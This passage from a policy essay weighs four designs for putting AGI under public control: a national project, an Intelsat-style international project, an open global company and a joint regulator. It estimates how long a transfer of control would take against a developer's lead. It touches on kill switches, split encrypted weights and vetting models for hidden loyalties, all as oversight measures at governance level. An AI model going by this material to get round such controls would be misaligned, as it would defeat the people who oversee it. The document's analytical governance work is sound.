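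Rozenshtein, a law professor, thinks the order had a plausible basis in export control law. But the letter set no standard for Anthropic to meet, and the two sides disagreed about what a tester had found. The government thought it was a way to turn Fable into a cyberweapon, while Anthropic thought it was a few minor flaws that other public models could find too. Officials reportedly had no plans to restrict those other models. The public got Fable 5 back after 18 days, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026). A body with permanent control of AGI would need published standards and an appeals process, because a mistake might last much longer.

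A right of appeal may also be worth little if the government has far better AI than the person appealing. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei suggests that anyone facing adverse government action should have access to AI at least as capable as what the government is using in the case. Under that rule, a government that had taken over a developer with a two-year lead would have to share some of the developer's AI with its opponents in court.

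These requirements can conflict, because a body that gives more people a say will usually take longer to set up, and the developer's lead limits the time available.

### Four designs

A transfer of control would have to cover the model's weights, the computing power, the staff's knowledge and the model's instructions. Four designs for a public role in AGI differ considerably in who would control each of these.

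| Design | Weights | Computing power | Staff | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National project | The government | The government | Public employees or contractors | The government |
| International project on the Intelsat model | Split among the founding countries | Data centers in several countries, with shared kill switches | Contracted companies | A two-thirds vote of member countries |
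| Open global investment company | The company | The company | The company | Its board and shareholders, within the law |
| Joint regulator | Each developer | Each developer | Each developer | Each developer, subject to a veto |

Only the national and international projects would clearly transfer control, but the other two options would be much less disruptive and could probably start sooner.

### A national project

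After the fight over OpenAI's leadership in 2023, the consultant Alex Leader's *Charting a New Course* (2023) proposed a national agency that would build AGI itself, under an elected government. Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (October 2026) makes a blunter case, comparing AI to a weapon of mass destruction and objecting to leaving oligarchs in control of it.

The best argument for public ownership is that governments have experience with political power and companies don't. MacAskill and Hadshar point out in Forethought's *AGI and World Government* that corporate boards were neither designed nor tested for governing countries, whereas democracies have long done so. They also expect a government to step in eventually if a private company gets close to AGI. A planned takeover would then be better than an improvised one. Barnett and Scher think a national project would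 make safeguards easier to impose and keep dangerous AI away from terrorists, and they rate its risk of misuse as low.

They also rate its risk of a permanent bad outcome, such as a lasting dictatorship, as high. Courts and elections would still exist, but they would have to restrain a government that had much better advice than anyone else and less need for officials who might refuse an unlawful order. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* notes that people have called for political control of every major technology, usually in the name of safety or security.

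Keeping the laboratory competent during a takeover is also a problem. The blogger jhallard, who spent a few years in a technical job at a leading laboratory, imagines in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* a government gradually forcing Anthropic to obey it. In this scenario, staff first work fewer late nights and write more memos to protect themselves. Three or four essential researchers leave within a month, and others have to learn systems that only those people understood. Investors and customers get nervous. By the time the government controls the company, the most advanced work is being done elsewhere.

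The pressures in this invented scenario are real. California doesn't enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, and many of the most valuable researchers are already rich enough to quit. However, jhallard assumes that the leading laboratories overtake one another every few weeks, whereas a developer three years ahead could slow down a good deal before anyone passed it. The bigger danger would then be departing researchers taking its methods to rivals and shortening the lead.

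The US government has so far preferred to buy shares. On June 5, 2026, President Trump said it might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, days after Senator Bernie Sanders had made a similar case, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*. Moon (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reports in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* that in July Sam Altman was suggesting that leading AI companies give 5% of their equity to American public funds. By November the government held stakes in 40 companies of all kinds. Klaassen (2026), in *The Invisible Hand Wasn’t Meant to Be Held by the State*, calls these stakes bids for control.

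A 5% stake would bring the public some of the profits, but a shareholder with 5% of the votes can't overrule a board. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* predicts that the US government will gain influence first through reporting and testing, then through conditions on training and release, and later through classified work inside the companies. According to the article, outright nationalization is likely only if these measures fail or there is a crisis. China's government has more ways to direct its companies, so it has even less need to seize them. Seizing them could also drive away the researchers it depends on.

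### An international project

Intelsat was an international organization that the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to own and run a global satellite communications system. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) presents it as proof that several countries can jointly build a technology with great commercial and strategic value. Members paid in capital, voted roughly in proportion to their use of the system, and shared the technology. An American company, COMSAT, managed Intelsat for the first 15 years, and other companies competed for the contracts to build the system.

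Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts this design. The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries essential to making chips: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. All members would ban frontier training outside the project, which would hire one or more existing companies to build AGI.

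The United States would have 52% of the votes and could decide most matters alone. Major decisions, such as the AI's basic principles or a release of weights, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founding members, or six of the nine. Any four founders could therefore block a major decision. The United States could also block one alone, because the other members could not reach two thirds of the votes without it.

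Other safeguards are physical, and are meant to stop the United States from taking everything for itself once the project has built AGI. Half the data centers would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches. If the technology allows, each founder would hold only part of the encrypted weights, and two thirds of the founders would have to cooperate to unlock the model.

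The best argument for this design is that governments would check one another from inside the project. Each would insist on limits because it would fear domination by the others. The project could also have a longer lead than any member would have alone, which would let it pause for a few months at dangerous moments. The plan offers the United States money, talent and a secure supply of chips to persuade it to join. US allies could also threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment.

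The main objection is that nine governments would be slow and would have trouble keeping secrets. They could also abuse their power together. Most of the world would have little say, which Forethought admits is unjust. It proposes offering other countries shares, cheap access to AI and promises to respect their sovereignty, but a monopoly could later break those promises.

MacAskill and Hadshar defend leaving most countries out of the governing group. They cite a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join. They also want each country's share of the votes fixed in advance, because if votes followed population, a country could gain power by creating huge numbers of digital citizens. But fixed shares could become very unfair as populations changed, and they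 don't resolve this problem. They also want members to renegotiate the whole arrangement after a set number of years, because people could design a better one after more thought and with help from AGI.

### An open global company

Bostrom would leave AGI with one or more ordinary companies and let people and governments worldwide buy shares. Rivals such as China could buy them too, perhaps with a cap of 20% for any one country. The host government could still regulate the company, block dangerous products and halt the development of stronger models. But it would promise not to nationalize the company or tax it punitively, and the company would spread its data centers across countries to make seizure harder.

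Most of this design already exists, which is its main advantage. It relies on property law, which has a long record that a new treaty organization would lack. Powerful people who owned shares would have a reason to defend the arrangement, and countries outside the United States would have an alternative to rushing to build their own AGI.

Bostrom argues that his model might also be fairer than American nationalization. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 if everyone has the same amount and close to 1 if one person has everything. The coefficient for global share ownership is about 0.90 to 0.92. If every American had an equal stake in AGI and the other 96% of humanity had none, the coefficient would be higher, at about 0.96.

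The comparison equates an American citizen's vote with a share. A poor American can vote against a government but can't buy much of an AI company, and the richest 1% of people own almost half of the world's wealth. Shareholder votes could be even more concentrated than ownership. In Bostrom's illustration, some shares carry one vote each and others carry 1,000. If the founders' 1,000-vote shares made up 1% of all shares and everyone else held one-vote shares, the founders would have 91% of the votes. Bostrom would like votes to be spread widely, but the design doesn't ensure it.

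The company's board could also misuse AGI. The host government would then have already given up its strongest remedy, because the promises that protect the company from a bad government would also bind a good one. The government could still regulate the company, provided officials could understand it and enforce rules on it even though it was far more capable than they were.

### A regulator that leaves developers in place

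Amodei wants mandatory outside tests of frontier models for four kinds of danger: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that makes the other three worse. Under his proposal, a government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed, as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an airplane. Democracies would coordinate their rules, but each would keep authority over its own companies. OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, Chris Lehane, has suggested an international mechanism that might include China, according to The Cairo Review. He mentioned the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites, as a template.

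A regulator would keep research teams together and leave several developers able to watch one another. It would also need far fewer people than a body that ran the laboratories. That makes it the easiest of the four designs to set up quickly. It also fits Amodei's view that neither governments nor companies can safely have AI entirely to themselves.

A regulator can refuse permission but can't run anything itself. Regulation would come close to a transfer of control only if the regulator could block releases and also stop training runs, limit internal use and order changes to a model's instructions. Amodei accepts that governments may need stronger powers if AI becomes more like nuclear material than like airplanes.

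A regulator can also abuse its power by going easy on friends and hard on critics. Defense Secretary Hegseth, who had been in a public dispute with Anthropic for months, celebrated the June order against it. Amodei's proposal would limit the regulator to the four dangers and add protections against political favoritism. A joint regulator might be harder to misuse, since officials in several countries would have to agree, but it would be slower to stop a dangerous model.

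### A time budget

A full transfer involves much the same steps under any design. Somebody has to establish that AI has reached the threshold for public control. The public body then has to obtain legal authority, secure the weights and computing power, and recruit people to run them. It has to check the models for dangerous behavior and hidden loyalties before relying on them, and then take over their instructions.

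The times in this table are illustrative. The unprepared government starts with no plan, while the prepared one already has a suitable law and a core staff.

| Stage | Months if unprepared | Months if prepared |
|---|---|---|
| Agree that AI has reached the threshold | 3 | 1 |
| Obtain legal authority | 6 | 2 |
| Secure weights and computing power, recruit staff | 12 | 3 |
| Check the models and take over their instructions | 6 | 4 |
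| Total | 27 | 10 |

An eight-month lead would be 19 months too short for the unprepared government and two months too short for the prepared one. A three-year lead would give the unprepared government 9 months to spare and the prepared one 26. The two to nine months in Greenblatt's Plan C would be too short for either. The one to three years in his Plan B would be enough for a prepared government, but an unprepared one would need a lead near the top of that range. These comparisons depend on the forward-looking gap, because the deadline is the day a rival builds an equally capable system outside the body's control.

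Some of these time estimates may be too short, because the leader's rivals start catching up when it reaches the threshold, whether or not officials know. If a company kept a model private for 15 weeks, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview before the public got a similar one, a government that found out only at release would lose those 15 weeks. People might then disagree about whether the model had reached the threshold. The Cairo Review points out that in June nobody clearly had the authority to decide whether a model was safe to release. Forethought's draft treaty would, if necessary, let an expert committee decide whether a model counts as AGI.

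The six-month estimate for legal authority depends on a crisis making Congress hurry. Amodei thinks Congress can take several years to act. The Defense Production Act already lets a president direct private industry for national defense. But its main powers were designed for steel mills and tank factories and fit AI awkwardly, as Lawfare explained in February 2026 during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. At the time, the law was due to expire that September.

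The Constitution also requires compensation when the government takes private property for public use. xAI has already used this argument against a California law that requires companies to describe their training data. A federal court refused to suspend the law because xAI hadn't shown that the law threatened any trade secrets (Lawfare). Seizing a model's weights would plainly affect trade secrets, so a company would have a much stronger case. If the leading developer agreed to hand over control, it would save most of this time.

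A public body could take over computing power faster than it could replace the staff. jhallard estimates that a government could turn existing data centers over to a new user within weeks, though new chips can take months or years to arrive. Replacing a whole laboratory's staff could take much longer than a year and might fail. Three months is realistic for a prepared government only if most of the developer's staff stay and work under contract, as the Atomic Energy Commission's contractors did. Security rules could make this harder. The June order barred Anthropic's own foreign researchers from the two models, and Rozenshtein notes that such a rule could exclude people needed to fix the models.

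The evidence on model checks is a little more encouraging. According to the think tank CEPA, an executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary 30-day period for the government to vet the most advanced models. METR's study of Anthropic took eleven weeks. Both suggest that a prepared team with the weights and training data could do a serious check in a few months, though neither was a full search for hidden loyalties.

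Taking over the AI's instructions means retraining the model and testing it again. It also requires a political decision about whose orders the AI should follow and what it should refuse, which nine governments could argue about for years. A body in a hurry might keep most of the developer's existing principles, remove the developer's right to change them on its own, and decide the rest later.

Some of the steps can overlap. If a government recruited staff and prepared data centers while lawyers obtained the authority to use them, only the longer of the two stages would count toward the total. The totals would then fall to 3 + 12 + 6 = 21 months and 1 + 3 + 4 = 8 months. The prepared government would finish just as an eight-month lead ran out, with no allowance for anything going wrong.

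### How long real bodies took

Intelsat and the IAEA are useful checks on these figures because governments wanted both and the United States pushed hard for them. The Intelsat dates come from Forethought, and the IAEA dates come from a timeline by the agency (IAEA, 2016).

| Body | Step | Date | Months since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat | President Kennedy announces the plan | May 1961 | 0 |
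| Intelsat | Congress passes a law | August 1962 | 15 |
| Intelsat | Countries sign interim agreements | August 1964 | 39 |
| Intelsat | Definitive agreements take effect | February 1973 | 141 |
| IAEA | President Eisenhower proposes the agency | December 1953 | 0 |
| IAEA | 81 countries approve its statute | October 1956 | 34 |
| IAEA | The statute takes effect | July 1957 | 43 |
| IAEA | First general conference | October 1957 | 46 |

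Both took longer than three years. If a leader were three years ahead and the world started setting up an organization only on the day the leader reached AGI, one founded as quickly as Intelsat would exist three months after the lead ended. It would still have to secure, staff and check what it took over. The 27-month budget for a transfer without preparation is therefore plausible only for a single government acting alone. If legal authority took 24 months, about the time between the American satellite law and the interim agreements, the total would rise to 45 months.

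Intelsat could have taken much longer to set up. The United States negotiated with a few allies instead of the whole United Nations, where it feared the Soviet Union would cause delays. The European countries also saved time by bargaining as a group. Most importantly, the members signed temporary agreements and put off their hardest disagreements. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes, though important decisions needed a further 12.5%. The permanent agreements later limited its share to 40%.

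The founding of the IAEA shows what the wider route involves. Twelve countries, including the Soviet Union, presented a draft statute to a conference at the United Nations (IAEA). After the conference approved the statute, it took another nine months for 26 countries to ratify it so that the agency could begin, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA celebrates 60th anniversary* (2017). A joint AI regulator that included China could face a similar delay.

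An AGI project might be harder to set up than Intelsat. In 1964 the American negotiators expected their technological advantage to shrink, so they gladly accepted less influence later in exchange for a quick agreement. A country that expected its lead in AGI to grow would have less reason to make that trade. America's allies have more bargaining power now than they did then, because they make essential chips and chipmaking machines. This gives the United States a stronger reason to include them, but they may hold out for better terms.

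Neither organization had to take over a working laboratory from an unwilling owner. Intelsat built something new, and COMSAT had ordered the first satellite before the interim agreements existed. But neither faced a deadline like the one AGI might create. Governments that believed a rival was about to gain overwhelming power might move much faster than governments did in the 1950s and 1960s, though fear could also make them trust one another less.

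### What automated research does to the deadline

A three-year lead lasts three years only if the nearest follower keeps to its expected speed. Suppose the follower needs 36 months at its present speed to reach the leader's current capability. If AI doubles the speed of its research, it needs only 18 months. In general, a lead of G months lasts G/k months if the follower works k times as fast.

| Follower's speed | An eight-month lead lasts | A three-year lead lasts | Enough for 10 months? | Enough for 27 months? |
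|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 8 months | 36 months | Only the three-year lead | Only the three-year lead |
| 1.5 times | 5.3 months | 24 months | Only the three-year lead | Neither |
| 2 times | 4 months | 18 months | Only the three-year lead | Neither |
| 4 times | 2 months | 9 months | Neither | Neither |

An unprepared government would need 27 months, so a three-year lead would be too short if the follower sped up by more than a third at the start. A speedup of that size is quite possible, since METR estimated that Anthropic was already improving its models about twice as fast as before. The speedup might come later in the lead, which would help a little. If the follower's speed doubled after a year, the lead would last 12 + 24 ÷ 2 = 24 months, which is still three months too short.

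At METR's rate, the length of tasks that the leader's models can do would grow about sevenfold during a ten-month transfer. The government might take charge of a different kind of system from the one its law was written for. Inspectors would have to repeat checks they had just finished, and the developer might hand more of its research to AI while it waited. Courts and legislatures can't easily double their speed in response. AI could help a public body read documents and test models, but the body would first need AI it trusted, preferably from someone other than the developer it was taking over.

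If the leader paused during the transfer, its systems would stop changing and the checks on them would stay up to date. But its rivals would still be catching up, so the deadline would stay the same. To gain more time, the public body would need the rivals to slow down too. With an eight-month lead and a ten-month transfer, they would have to stop for two months or work at 80% of their usual speed. If the transfer took 27 months, they would have to stop for 19 months or work at about 30% of their usual speed.

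Amodei wants developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one, and that wait could supply those two months. But developers could continue the research with older models during the wait, and an American law wouldn't bind a Chinese follower. A government that expected to need the extra time would do better to negotiate a complete pause in advance.

The government could also stop domestic developers first and arrange the transfer afterward. The June order shows how quickly this can happen. But that order covered only access by foreign nationals, so American employees could in principle have kept using the models for research. An order meant to allow time for a transfer would also have to cover training and internal use. It would need an expiry date and a quick court hearing, or a temporary stop could become a permanent seizure that no legislature had approved.

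### When a shorter lead would do

Preparation shortens the estimated timeline more than any other factor, by 17 months. Most of the work could begin before anyone has AGI. A legislature could define the threshold, name the body and decide on compensation. The body could hire and train a core staff and sign contracts that took effect only when AI reached the threshold. Outside evaluators already working at the developers could shorten the first and last stages, since they would know what the models could do and where to look for problems.

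A prepared body could manage with less than ten months if it already shared control of something important, such as a new model's weights. If the weights were split from the beginning, as Forethought suggests, the developer could not run the model without the body's consent while officials finished the other steps. Such a split would be far easier to arrange for a future model than for one that a company already had in full.

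A regulator would also need less time than a body that ran the laboratories, though it would have less control. If it could skip the third stage entirely, the totals would fall to 15 and 7 months. It would still need some inspectors and access to records, but a well-prepared regulator might just be ready within an eight-month lead.

Interim terms help in a similar way, because a temporary body needs only enough agreement to begin. Forethought's draft treaty would expire no later than five years after AGI or 2045, whichever came first, and its members would then have to agree on a permanent arrangement. But if the temporary body controlled AGI before then, its members might have the power to ignore the deadline, so the kill switches and divided weights would have to stay in place after the first agreement expired.

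A public body with authority over every developer close to the threshold would hardly need any of them to have a lead, because no company could overtake another by staying outside it. Congress could create such a body for the American developers, which are often only months apart, but the Chinese developers Moonshot and DeepSeek would come under it only through an agreement with Beijing. Without that agreement, the time available would be the US lead over China, which averaged seven months by Epoch AI's backward-looking measure. The forward-looking gap may be longer if the limits on chips hold.
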